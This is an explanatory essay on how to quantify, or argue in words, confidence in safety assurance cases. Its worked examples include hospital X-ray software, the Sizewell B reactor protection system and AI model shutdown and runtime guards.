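P is the confidence in the argument, and each R is the risk in the situation given in its brackets. Suppose the hospital expects 0.05 serious delays a year, or one every 20 years, if its argument is right, and one a year if it is wrong. With 90% confidence, the total is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145 a year, or about one every seven years. Most of that comes from the 10% chance that the argument is wrong. Halving this chance would remove about a third of the expected delays, while halving the delays that occur when the argument is right would remove less than a sixth.

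On these figures, the hospital should pay for more evidence before it pays for better software. The verdict that its case is sound would not have shown this. The weak point is the figure of one delay a year, because it describes a situation that the safety case was meant to rule out and probably does not analyse.

### Why seven good premises may not be enough

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to their claim about detecting a new type of attack and taking the model offline within seven days. It has three subclaims:

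- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of finding that the top claim no longer holds.

Each of the three subclaims has one confidence figure for its evidence and one for its side-claim. A further side-claim, that the three activities follow one another without delay, brings the total to seven figures. If all seven were equal, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the parent claim. The product rule gives 0.95^(1/7) = 99.27%, and the sum of doubts gives 1 − 0.05/7 = 99.29%.

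Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach this where a leaf depends on a judgement about the future. A full safety case is also much larger. If it had 100 independent premises, each held with 99.3% confidence, confidence in its top claim would be about 50%. Raising that to 95% would require about 99.95% confidence in each premise, and few experts can tell 99.3% from 99.95% when judging how executives would behave.

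Barrett and colleagues also ran the calculation with lower figures, which they made up, so the results don't describe any real developer. After allowing for the side-claims, the figures were 48% for detection, 81% for revision and 56% for taking the model offline. Their product is about 22%, or 17% with the seventh figure set at 80%. The three doubts are 52%, 19% and 44%, which add up to more than 100%, so adding the doubts gives a lower bound of zero on confidence. The two rules give nearly the same result when doubts are small, but their results are far apart when doubts are large.

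Comparisons based on these numbers are more reliable than the numbers themselves. In the example, one defeater is evidence that novel attacks have stayed hidden for weeks, and refuting it would raise the confidence from 17% to 25%. Another is evidence that companies ignore their shutdown protocols under pressure, and refuting it would raise the confidence from 17% to 20%. Barrett and colleagues decide which defeater to investigate first by combining this gain with the effort required and the chance that the defeater will be confirmed. With equal weights, however, the chances of 75% and 65% affect the ranking far more than the gains of 8 and 3 points, so the ranking hardly depends on the argument. Barrett and colleagues recommend checking how much the choice of weights matters.

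Bloomfield and Rushby stress that the absolute values "carry little significance" and that assessors should use the numbers to compare arguments, or parts of one argument. This undercuts the proposal that developers use the numbers to decide when to stop working on an argument, because that requires comparing an absolute value with a threshold. A developer can still find the weakest part of her argument with relative values alone.

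### Rules that depend on why there are several subclaims

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the sum and the product for general use. With both, confidence falls towards the top of an argument, and the result depends almost entirely on the leaves and hardly at all on how the argument uses them. Their 2024 paper points out that deleting a branch raises the calculated confidence. If the hospital deleted the leaf about portable scanners, its figure would rise from 90.3% to 95.1%, although it had learned nothing new. A reviewer should notice that the side-claim now lacks support, but the calculated figure would not show this.

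The method in the December 2025 report starts from the ways a parent claim could be false, weighted by how likely each is. Each subclaim rules out some of these ways, and the assessor then has to ask which ones each subclaim rules out.

**Diverse subclaims** support the same claim by different means. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a developer wants to show that a program has no unreachable code, such as disabled debugging code that a fault might switch on. Testing makes her 95% confident of this, and static analysis makes her 90% confident. If the two methods fail independently, the doubts multiply, and a problem gets past both 5% × 10% = 0.5% of the time. The second subclaim therefore raises her confidence to 99.5% instead of lowering it.

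The result depends heavily on how independent the subclaims are. With two subclaims at 49% each, the rule gives 74%, but the true figure could be from 49%, if both rule out the same problems, to 98%, if they rule out entirely different ones. The developer therefore needs a side-claim that her methods are diverse and independent enough. If she is 90% confident in that, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by that figure too and get about 89.5%.

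This 89.5% is lower than the 95% the developer had from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby take the drop as a sign that diversity adds little when the side-claim is doubtful. But their own report shows that two such subclaims together deserve at least as much confidence as the better one, however closely they are related. If the methods are not independent, the developer loses the benefit of combining them but still has her tests. Her overall confidence should therefore be at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. The 89.5% figure makes sense only if the testing would also be discredited when the side-claim fails.

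**Partitioned subclaims** each cover a separate set of circumstances, such as different hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a system with 60% of its risk from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, including both at once. The confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The rule takes a weighted average:

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

Multiplying by 99% for the side-claim that the list is complete and has no overlaps gives 89.6%.

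An average of this kind is appropriate when the system will face one of the three situations and nobody knows which. If the claim is that the system can cope with all three during its working life, every subclaim must be true. The doubts of 10%, 5% and 20% then add up to 35%, which guarantees a confidence of only 65%, before allowing for the side-claim. Critics have used similar averages to construct cases where one very weak subclaim barely affects the result. Bloomfield and Rushby rely on the earlier soundness check to catch such a subclaim.

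**Cumulative subclaims** build on one another, so the assessor multiplies the confidence in the first by the confidence in the second assuming the first is true, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby put Barrett and colleagues' cyber example in this group because the developer can't revise the safety case in response to an attack that nobody has detected. The subclaims are already conditional, since the revision is due within five days "of a novel cyber attack being detected". Multiplying 48%, 81% and 56% is therefore correct rather than approximate, and the new method leaves the 22% unchanged.

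The 22% is the chance that the developer meets all three deadlines, but the parent claim requires only that everything happens within seven days. If detection took two days and revision took four, the developer could still take the model offline in time, so confidence in the parent claim could be higher than 22%.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules on three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

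| How the subclaims support the parent | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The parent needs all of them, and their relation is unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| The parent needs all of them, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply 90% by conditional values of 89% and 95% | 76.1% |
| Each covers separate circumstances, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | Take the weighted average | 86.5% |
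| They rule out the same problems | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| They are diverse and independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of rule moves the result from 55% to 99.7%, a bigger change than most arguments about a leaf would make. A developer who wants a high figure has an incentive to call her subclaims diverse, so a reviewer should question that description as closely as the numbers. Confidence in the hospital's top claim remains about 90% under the new rules, because its three leaves do different jobs and the claim needs all of them.

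Some relations are too complicated for any of these formulas. For instance, a mistake in a program's specification can mislead both the programmers and the people who decide what counts as a correct test result, so a faulty program may pass. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network for such steps, which is a diagram of which uncertain things depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each. When someone changes one entry, software updates the whole diagram.

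In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a faulty system passes its tests 33% of the time, but only 13% of the time if the developers first make sure that the specification is easy to test against. Confidence in a system that has passed rises just from 99.5% to 99.85%, so a reader who saw only those figures would miss most of the improvement. Bloomfield and Rushby say they plucked the inputs "from the air" and that the relationships matter more than the values. Somebody has to design each network by hand, because an argument diagram does not record these dependencies.

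### Two ways to count a residual doubt

Suppose the hospital has accepted the doubt about portable scanners as residual. Bloomfield and Rushby allow the hospital to leave that doubt out of the calculation, on the grounds that the risk assessment has already shown it to be negligible. The remaining doubts are 2% and 3%, so the doubt in the top claim is at most 5%.

Alternatively, the hospital can assign a probability, here 95%, that the residual doubt has no effect, and carry it upwards like any other leaf. It has to justify the figure in writing, based on how likely the harm is, how bad it could be and how often the problem could occur. The doubt in the top claim is then at most 10%. The evidence and the software are the same in both calculations, so a decision-maker who sees either figure needs to know how the hospital treated its residual doubts.

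Doing both calculations is a useful check, because including a doubt that really is negligible should barely change the result. When one doubt accounts for half of the total, as it does here, the hospital should look again at its reasons for leaving it out. The check also works for doubts that are negligible only in small numbers. If each dismissed warning from a static-analysis tool had a 0.1% chance of hiding a serious bug, ten warnings would add at most 1 percentage point to the total doubt, and a hundred would add at most 10.

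The check works only if the probability refers to the right thing. Bloomfield and Rushby define it in one passage as the confidence that the doubt will have "no impact", and in another as the confidence that it poses "only negligible risk". The hospital might be only 60% sure that portable scanners make no difference to the software, but 95% sure that any difference is too small to matter to patients. It should use the 95%, because its top claim is that the software is reliable enough. Using the 60% would add 40 points of doubt to the top claim, mostly for differences the hospital had already judged harmless.

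## The view that doubt belongs inside the claim itself

The hospital's top claim, that its software is reliable enough, contains no number, so its assessors can be 90% confident in it without telling a reader how many collapsed lungs the software might miss. The hospital could instead claim, "We are 95% confident that the software misses fewer than 7% of collapsed lungs on portable films." This claim includes both a limit on the software's miss rate and the assessors' confidence in that limit, given what they know.

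Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that a proper assessment of risk needs both numbers. They recall that software experts once objected that a failure probability is meaningless for a program, because a program always fails in the same way when exactly the same circumstances recur. They reply that nobody knows beforehand which circumstances will make the program fail or when those will arise, and the probability describes this uncertainty.

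Bloomfield and Rushby also advise developers to state the probability in the claim itself when a decision depends on an explicit figure. Assessors could then treat chance variation as part of the claim and express lack of knowledge as their degree of confidence in it.

### One set of evidence, many claims

The hospital's clean run of 40 films supports many different claims. Suppose that before the test an assessor thought every miss rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Her confidence afterwards that the rate is below y is 1 − (1 − y)^41, which gives these pairs:

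| Claim about the miss rate | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 34% |
| Below 3% | 71% |
| Below 7% | 95% |
| Below 11% | 99% |

With the same evidence, she can make a strong claim with low confidence or a weak claim with high confidence. The hospital should therefore fix its limit before it looks at the results. If it can tolerate a miss rate of at most 5%, the relevant figure in the table is 88% confidence, even though a weaker claim would let it report 95%.

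Many safety standards sort systems into bands of failure rate, and the same trade-off determines which band a system belongs in. The international standard IEC 61508 calls these bands "safety integrity levels". For a system that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, the levels are based on the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when it has to act. Level 2 covers probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01, and the less strict level 1 covers 0.01 to 0.1.

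Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright modelled an assessor who thinks the most likely probability of failure is 0.003, well inside level 2. Her uncertainty is lopsided, because the true figure can't be below zero but could be many times higher than 0.003. If the spread is wide enough that her average is 0.01, at the edge of level 1, she is about 67% confident that the system meets level 2 and 99.9% confident that it meets level 1. An assessor who moves such a system down a level is using the average, which includes her doubt, instead of the most likely value.

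Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts to judge a safety system from a nuclear research project. Three doubters gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it met level 2, yet their beliefs implied an average failure rate of 0.01, again on the boundary. The experiment was small and covered one system, and Bloomfield and colleagues use it only to show that lopsided uncertainty is plausible. IEC 61508 does not specify how confident an assessor must be that software meets its level. When the argument rests mainly on having followed a prescribed process, they suggest claiming a level at least two lower.

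### The reactor protection software at Sizewell B

British regulators faced this trade-off in the early 1990s, when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) describe the case in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. The reactor's primary protection system ran on software, and the original requirement was a probability of failure on demand no worse than 0.0001. The evidence included tests, static analysis and the quality of the production process, but nuclear experts could not agree that it supported this figure with enough confidence.

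The reactor also had a simpler, hardware-based secondary protection system. Reviewers went back to the safety case for the whole plant and found that 0.001 would be enough for the software, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the hardware. The regulators accepted the plant on that basis.

The weaker claim was acceptable because the plant could rely more on its hardware system. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software and hardware together are allowed to fail on one demand in ten million. If they failed independently, the software could fail on one demand in 10,000 and the hardware on one in 1,000, or the other way round. Engineers can't simply assume independence, because one event might disable both systems. Likewise, the hospital can accept a higher miss rate only if it can show that the radiologist will still find the missed collapses in time.

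Some time after the reactor received its licence, testers put the software through extensive trials that represented real operation. The results supported the reduced claim of 0.001 with high confidence, but the regulators had accepted that claim before this direct evidence existed.

Bishop and colleagues found no clear record of how confident the assessors were in the 0.001 figure, or how confident the regulators needed to be. Under British safety law, operators are expected to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". After Sizewell B, members of a government study group suggested that operators should also be "as confident as reasonably practicable" that they have achieved the stated level. Nobody had adopted this suggestion by 2011, although the nuclear regulator's principles did require independent checks to build confidence.

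### How much a safety margin is worth

At one stage, the Sizewell discussions seemed to include the argument that experts who were fairly confident the probability of failure was below 0.0001 could claim only 0.001 and, because the margin was so large, treat that claim as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this reasoning is justified.

Suppose an expert has doubt x about the claim that the probability of failure on demand is at most y, and will commit herself to nothing else. To her, the chance that the system fails on the next demand is the average of all the possible failure probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The worst average that fits her statement makes every possibility as bad as it can be. A share 1 − x of her belief then sits exactly at y, and the remaining share x sits at 1, which means a system that always fails. So:

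chance of failure on the next demand ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If she is 95% confident in a failure probability of 0.0001, then x is 0.05 and y is 0.0001, so the bound is 0.050095, or about 5%. That is about 500 times the probability she claimed, and nearly all of it comes from her doubt.

To guarantee 0.001 from a claim of 0.0001, she needs x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x = 0.001, which gives a doubt of x ≈ 0.0009, or 99.91% confidence. The tempting reasoning therefore holds only for someone far more certain than "fairly confident". However strong the claim is, the guaranteed figure can never be lower than the doubt. Guaranteeing 0.00001 would take more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues think people would not believe an expert who professed this.

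The expert's 5% doubt concerns a single fact, whether the system is as good as she thinks, which is the same on every demand. It is not a failure rate that applies afresh to each demand, which would make a system facing 1,000 demands almost certain to fail. There is a 95% chance that the system is as good as she thinks, and such a system has at least a 90.5% chance of surviving 1,000 demands. Her chance of seeing no failure is therefore at least 0.95 × 0.905, or 86%. Bishop and colleagues warn that each question of this kind needs its own worst case.

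The bound is also severe because it uses little of what the expert knows. After the 40 clean films, the assessor who had thought every rate equally likely puts the chance of a miss on the next collapsed lung at 1 in 42, or 2.4%. If she reports only that she is 95% confident in a rate below 7%, a reader who applies the bound gets nearly 12%. She could close much of this gap by reporting several rows of the table.

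### The risk if the argument is wrong

The bound assumes that if the expert is wrong, the system always fails. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a milder assumption, that she is wrong by no more than a factor of 100. If she has 95% confidence in 0.0001, the failure probability is at most 0.01 if she is wrong, and the bound on the chance of failure on the next demand drops from 5% to about 0.06%. To guarantee 0.001, she would need about 91% confidence instead of 99.91%. Almost all of this gain comes from the factor of 100, which Bloomfield and colleagues say is harder to defend.

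Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommend estimating how wrong an assessment might be. They call this technique a "chain of confidence" and cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Dependability Assessment of Software for Safety Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2018). A single link of the chain has the same form as their formula for overall risk, which averages the risk if the argument is right, weighted by confidence, and the risk if it is wrong, weighted by doubt.

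Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in an argument. The probability of failure on demand is 0.00001 if the argument is right and 0.01 if it is wrong:

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0000095 + 0.0005 ≈ 0.0005

As in the hospital's case, most of the total, here about 98%, comes from the doubt. If a backup cut the risk to 0.001 in the case where the argument is wrong, the total would fall to about 0.00006. This helps explain why a simple second system was so useful at Sizewell B.

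The figure of 0.01 is also open to doubt, so the assessor applies the formula again. If she is 90% confident in 0.01 and otherwise assumes certain failure, the risk when the argument is wrong becomes 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. The total rises to about 0.0055, more than ten times the first answer. She could repeat this indefinitely, so she needs a last figure that doesn't depend on the argument she is doubting, which a tested backup can supply. If she has no such figure, the safe choice is to use 1 at the last step, as in the bound.

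### Learning from operation without failure

The worst case behind the bound is a system that always fails, and a single passed test rules it out. Even a system that fails half the time is unlikely to pass ten tests. Conservative Bayesian inference uses such evidence. The expert again states only one claim and her doubt about it, then observes n demands without a failure. Among the prior beliefs that fit her statement, the method finds the one that gives the highest chance of failure on the next demand, given those n successes.

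Bishop and colleagues prove that this worst belief still has two points. A share 1 − x sits at y, as before, but the share x moves down from 1 to some lower value z. If z is very high, the clean run makes it almost impossible. If z is close to y, being wrong does little harm. The worst value lies in between, and after 50 clean demands it is about 0.02. Averaging the two points, after weighting each by how likely it makes the clean run, gives:

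chance of failure on the next demand ≤ [(1 − x) × y(1 − y)^n + x × z(1 − z)^n] / [(1 − x) × (1 − y)^n + x × (1 − z)^n]

For an expert who starts with a claim of 0.0005, their results include:

| Demands without failure | Bound if she starts 90% confident | Bound if she starts 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.05% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 100 | 0.089% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

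The first few successes help the most, and high starting confidence greatly reduces the testing needed. To bring the chance of failure on the next demand below 0.1%, the expert who starts 99% confident needs at most 10 demands without a failure, and the one who starts 90% confident needs at most 100. An assessor who starts by thinking every failure rate equally likely needs about 1,000. Reaching 99% confidence that the failure rate itself is below 0.001 takes 4,602, by Bishop and colleagues' figures.

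A reviewer should therefore examine the starting confidence as closely as the operating record. Ten successes barely help distinguish a failure rate of 0.0005 from one of 0.005, since a system at the worse rate would pass all ten 95% of the time. The result is low because the expert was already confident and the successes ruled out the most harmful failure rates, so the result is a guess if her 99% was a guess.

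The bound also never falls below her original claim, however long the system runs, because all her belief in low failure rates is at 0.0005. The bound could fall lower if she believed the system may have no faults. Suppose her 99% confidence in 0.0005 now includes a 50% chance that the system has no faults. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the bound is about 0.019% instead of 0.050%.

Bishop and colleagues think that experts would find it easier to justify believing that a program is perfect than that it has a tiny failure rate. A simple design and a mathematical proof of correctness are reasons to think that the engineers made no mistakes, but not that a complicated program with known weaknesses fails only once in ten million demands.

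Operators can also begin with less exposure. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an airliner's first day in service does not require assurance for the lifetime of every aircraft of that type. Assurance for the first few aircraft over the first few months is enough, and their failure-free record can then support a larger fleet. About 10,000 hours of testing might therefore be adequate, instead of the billion hours that testing alone would take. If each failure-free period supports a forecast ten times as long, as in their example with 95% prior confidence, the total hours multiply by 11 each time, so five steps would take 10,000 hours past a billion.

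The people on the first flights bear more of the remaining doubt than those who fly later. Bloomfield and colleagues, who propose giving a system a provisional safety level and raising it after a period of operation, likewise say that the risk analysis has to include the early period of greater risk. Whether to deploy a system this way is a separate decision.

### When the system or its use changes

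All these calculations use recorded failures to predict future ones, and they assume that both come from the same system, used in the same way. Past demands must be typical of future ones, just as the hospital's test films must be like those in daily use.

The operator must also notice every failure. If the hospital learns of a missed collapse only when the radiologist sees it, a collapse that the radiologist also misses is counted as a success or never recorded. If the hospital notices only half of the misses, a clean run of 40 provides about as much evidence as a clean run of 20 with perfect checking.

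Software updates break the first assumption. The term (1 − y)^n multiplies the same probability n times, which makes sense only if one version of the software faced all n demands. An operator can still carry some confidence over to the next version, but it needs a reason to think that the update did no damage. Take the expert who started 99% confident in 0.0005 and has seen 1,000 clean demands, so that her bound is 0.0504%. The supplier then issues an update, and she is 99% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. If she allows for the worst in the other 1%, her new bound is:

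0.99 × 0.000504 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105

This is where she was before the first demand. In the worst case, a doubt of only 1% about the update cancels the benefit of 1,000 successes. A short run of the new version without failures would recover most of that benefit, as the table shows. But with monthly updates, the hospital would never see enough collapsed lungs between updates to reach the lower rows of the table.

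Some changes weaken the old record more than others. When engineers make a small correction to a conventional program, they may be able to show which parts it can affect and argue that the rest behaves as before. Retraining a machine-learning model can alter its behaviour on any input, including those it used to handle well. The developer usually can't predict these effects, and so has less reason to apply the old record to the retrained model.

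The design of such models also gives developers little initial reason for confidence. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby add that methods such as random testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, give very low confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference can still use a failure-free record, but a developer without justified starting confidence is in a similar position to the assessor who needed 1,000 demands where the expert needed ten.

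For these systems, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a "guard", a simpler component that checks the model's output while it runs. Engineers can understand a guard well enough to justify high confidence in it, and can leave it unchanged when they retrain the model. The guard's record of clean operation then carries over more easily, though not automatically, since a retrained model may make kinds of mistakes that the guard has never had to catch.

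## The view that doubt should be argued in words and not calculated

Any calculation of confidence starts from numbers that somebody chose, such as 95% confidence in a side-claim or 99% confidence that the failure rate is low. Sceptics accept the probability theory applied to these numbers, but object that nobody has shown the results to be a trustworthy basis for putting a dangerous system into service. They also object that readers may trust a bad judgement more when it is given as a percentage. They would rather the people making the case wrote down what they doubt and why they find that doubt acceptable.

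In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016), both of NASA, examined 12 methods from 15 papers. *Safety Science* published a version of the study a year later (Graydon and Holloway, 2017). Five of the methods use Bayesian networks and one uses weighted averages. The other six use Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory. These theories split an assessor's belief into a share for the claim, a share against it and an undecided share.

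Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on the people who propose a method. They found no empirical test of ten of the 12 methods, and the papers mostly offered an example in which the method gave a plausible answer. The designers of another method had asked 31 master's students to rate the steps of some arguments on a five-point scale. The method's results typically differed from the students' ratings by about one point, and when students rated the same step twice, their own two ratings differed by nearly as much. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but the designers had used the same ratings to set the method's parameters, and students may judge arguments badly. The evidence for the last method was a survey of 21 safety experts after a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate and eight had no view either way, but they had no data from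 which to judge its accuracy.

Graydon and Holloway then looked for cases where the methods fail. They reproduced the methods' own worked examples and altered them, for instance by making one input extremely bad, but kept the proposers' formulas and weights so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the methods. Nine of the 12 methods gave implausible results. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no worked example and the third had one that was unsuitable for altering.

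### One bad hazard among twenty

One of the altered arguments concerns a system with 21 hazards. The developers used mathematical proof to show that they eliminated 20 of them, and other evidence to show that the last is rare enough. Each proof starts with a score of 0.80 for the claim, 0.10 against and 0.10 undecided. Ayoub and colleagues' method then gives the top claim a score of 0.801.

Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence that one of the 20 hazards had been eliminated to 0.05 for and 0.90 against. The top claim's score fell only to 0.765. Under the method, the argument is still acceptable because 0.765 is far above the undecided share of 0.096. A manager who looked only at the result would approve a system with a hazard that is probably still there.

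The arithmetic is easier to follow in Yamamoto's method, which scores each claim from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied) and takes averages. Nine of the ten hazards score 2. The tenth scores −1, because the only evidence is the responsible engineer's opinion that nobody has dealt with it properly. The ten hazards average 1.7, and averaging that with another subclaim that scores 2 gives the top claim 1.85, which still counts as strongly satisfied. Each extra hazard makes the bad one count for less, although a single uncontrolled hazard can cause an accident.

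### Cutting one subclaim into ten

The number of hazards on a list is partly the engineer's choice, since the same dangerous conditions can be described as one hazard or as nine. Merging hazards can lower the scores even though the system and the evidence stay the same. Merging Yamamoto's nine good hazards into one lowers the average over hazards from 1.7 to 0.5 and the score of the top claim from 1.85 to 1.25. In Ayoub's method, merging 19 good hazards into one lowers the score of the top claim from 0.765 to 0.079, which makes the argument unacceptable.

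Bloomfield and Rushby retell the objection with simpler figures. A claim has two subclaims, one held with 95% confidence and one with 50%, so the average is 72.5%. Somebody then divides the first subclaim into ten smaller ones and gives each of them 95%:

(10 × 95% + 50%) / 11 = 90.9%

They call this example contrived. If a developer divides a test campaign into ten parts, each part contains less evidence, so confidence in each should be lower and the overall figure should not change wildly.

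They are right about the parts, but a plain average still goes wrong. Suppose an assessor starts by thinking every miss rate equally likely. After 300 X-rays without a miss, she would be 95% confident that the hospital's software misses fewer than 1% of collapsed lungs. After 30, she would be only 27% confident. If she splits the 300 X-rays into ten parts of 30 and averages those parts with the 50% subclaim, she gets about 29%. Averaging the undivided campaign with the same subclaim gives 72.5%.

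A better remedy is to weight each subclaim by its share of the risk, which is Bloomfield and Rushby's own rule for subclaims that cover separate circumstances. If the first subclaim carries half the risk, its ten parts share that half. With 95% confidence in each part, the result is 72.5% however many parts there are. But somebody has to justify the weights. Graydon and Holloway found that wherever the papers gave weights for a list of hazards, the weights were equal, with no advice on how to choose them.

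### A hazard list that nobody believes

Zhao and colleagues applied their Bayesian network to a very common argument, that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. With 90% confidence that the hazards were gone and 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, the network gave 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list to 0.1%, meaning the assessor was almost certain it had missed something, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

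This happens because one table in the network gives at least an 80% chance that the premises are adequate, even when the list is incomplete. Confidence in safety can therefore never fall below 80% of 90%, or 72%, however poor the list is. Zhao and colleagues had called the table "very arbitrary" and left it to experts and stakeholders to settle in practice.

Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by the confidence in the side-claim instead. That gives 76.5% for the original example and 0.09% for the altered one. (They report 0.009%, because they misquote the 0.1% as 0.01%.)

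### What a check for soundness catches

Bloomfield and Rushby's main reply is that they calculate nothing until assessors have judged the argument sound. No assessor would accept that the developers had eliminated a hazard when the evidence suggests they had not, or that a hazard list is complete when the assessor is almost sure it isn't. In either case, the top claim would lose its support and the calculation would not begin.

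This resolves the examples in which one input is terrible. It also gives the sceptics much of what they want, because people find the problem by reading the argument, before anyone calculates a percentage.

The reply does not help when every input is good enough to pass. Suppose two subclaims have 99% and 90% confidence, for an average of 94.5%. Splitting the first into ten subclaims at 99% each raises the average to 98.2% and cuts the doubt by two thirds, without any new evidence. An assessor could judge both versions sound, so only properly chosen weights would prevent the error.

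A check for soundness can also let through a weak subclaim, one that assessors judge true but with less certainty than the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this and see it as a reason to calculate. Whether calculating helps depends on how the confidences are combined. With 19 subclaims at 95% and one at 60%, the average is 93.25%, so a reader of the final figure would hardly notice the weak one. Multiplying the confidences gives 23%, against 36% if all 20 were at 95%, which makes the weakness easier to notice. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the product as a supplement for this purpose. A reviewer could also just read the list of 20 figures and ask about the 60%.

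Graydon and Holloway accept that a method with some absurd results might still be right more often than unaided judgement, but say its proposers would have to show this by experiment or from historical records. Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests: whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. Passing only the first would prove little, since a method that always reported "medium confidence" would pass it.

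Another objection is the amount of work. Zhao's method needs nine probabilities and a table for every step, and a full safety case may have thousands of steps. Few of the papers explain what a decision-maker should do with the result, so a reader cannot tell whether 80% is enough.

### A second argument, about confidence

Sceptics still need some way to deal with doubt. Hawkins and colleagues (2011), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, proposed writing two arguments. The safety argument explains how the developers have controlled each hazard. A separate confidence argument explains why a reader should believe the safety argument. (Graydon was one of the paper's four authors, so he had helped to develop an alternative before he criticised the calculations.)

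The confidence argument attaches to particular steps of reasoning, pieces of evidence and statements about context in the safety argument. For each one, the people making the case record what they don't know, which Hawkins and colleagues call an "assurance deficit". They then describe what they have done to reduce the deficit and argue that what remains is tolerable.

The entry for the hospital's test results might read: "The tests included only 40 X-rays from portable scanners, so the miss rate on these could be as high as 7.2%. Collecting more would take years. Meanwhile, a radiologist reads every X-ray, and a missed patient waits about six minutes longer." A reader who disagrees can point to the sentence she rejects, which she could not do if the entry gave only "95% confidence in the side-claim".

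Sceptics do not object to the numbers in the entry, such as the miss rate, which comes from counting X-rays. They object to stating 95% confidence in an argument, because that figure is somebody's opinion of the argument.

Keeping the two arguments apart makes the safety argument shorter, but a busy reader may skip the confidence argument, which contains the doubts. The confidence argument can also become very long. One of the 12 methods in the NASA study has a template for it with at least 51 elements to fill in for every piece of evidence. Like a percentage, "tolerable" has no agreed threshold, so two reviewers could read the hospital's entry and disagree about whether six minutes matters.

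Hafver and colleagues set out stricter conditions in words. They treat a claim as true only if the evidence points consistently one way after a search for contrary evidence, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and its source and methods are trustworthy. Otherwise the claim is uncertain, unless the people making the case can reasonably treat it as an assumption, for example because they can enforce it or detect when it fails.

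Hafver and colleagues applied the method to software that finds cracks in photographs. In tests, the software found about as many cracks as experts who looked at the same photographs. Nobody had settled whether experts would find more by inspecting the structure itself, so the top claim, that the software was as good as a close-up inspection, stayed uncertain. Hafver and colleagues would not accept an argument that still had this kind of uncertainty. They have not tried the method on real cases, and its three labels do not distinguish trivial doubts from grave ones.

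### Seven doubts out of nine

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute, developed eliminative argumentation, which builds confidence in a claim by ruling out "defeaters", or reasons the claim might be false. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon. A hundred successful tests add little confidence if they all rule out the same defeater. The people making the case list the defeaters, eliminate as many as they can and report how many they eliminated, such as "seven out of nine".

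The count is mainly useful for directing the reader to the two doubts that remain. It is not a 78% probability, because nobody has defined how much each eliminated doubt adds to confidence.

Comparing the counts of two arguments makes little sense. A team that thought of one doubt and eliminated it would score one out of one, while a more careful team might score 70 out of 90. The count also depends on how the team divides its doubts, just as the averages do. If the hospital replaced one open doubt about portable scanners with three, about small collapses, twisted patients and chest drains, its score would fall from seven out of nine to seven out of 11, even though the new list described the problem better. The count also leaves out doubts that nobody recorded.

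Some researchers have nevertheless turned the count into a probability. *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution* (2016) treats it as a ratio and maps it to a spread of possible values, to show how uncertain the confidence itself is. In the simplest calculation of this kind, seven out of nine gives an average of 73% and a 95% range from 44% to 93%. The range is wide because the list is short. But the formula was made for repeated trials of the same kind, such as X-rays of similar patients, and the nine doubts differ from one another. The two still open may be the hardest to resolve, or the only ones about something that could kill somebody.

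### What practitioners use

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2025), whose study Barrett and colleagues cite, interviewed 19 practitioners who had contributed to real assurance cases. They asked a set list of questions and sorted the answers into themes. The most common ways of gaining confidence were review by colleagues, a search for defeaters and comparison with checklists. Participants preferred verbal methods and had misgivings about numerical ones. Their reasons for not using formal methods, whether verbal or numerical, included the extra work, poor guidance, results that are subjective or hard to interpret, and doubts about whether the methods can be trusted.

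Nineteen people cannot represent a whole profession, and what they prefer may not be what works. Their answers could reflect habit or lack of time just as well as good judgement. Still, the study shows that the sceptics' position is close to ordinary practice, so many developers would have to do something new if a regulator asked for calculated confidence.

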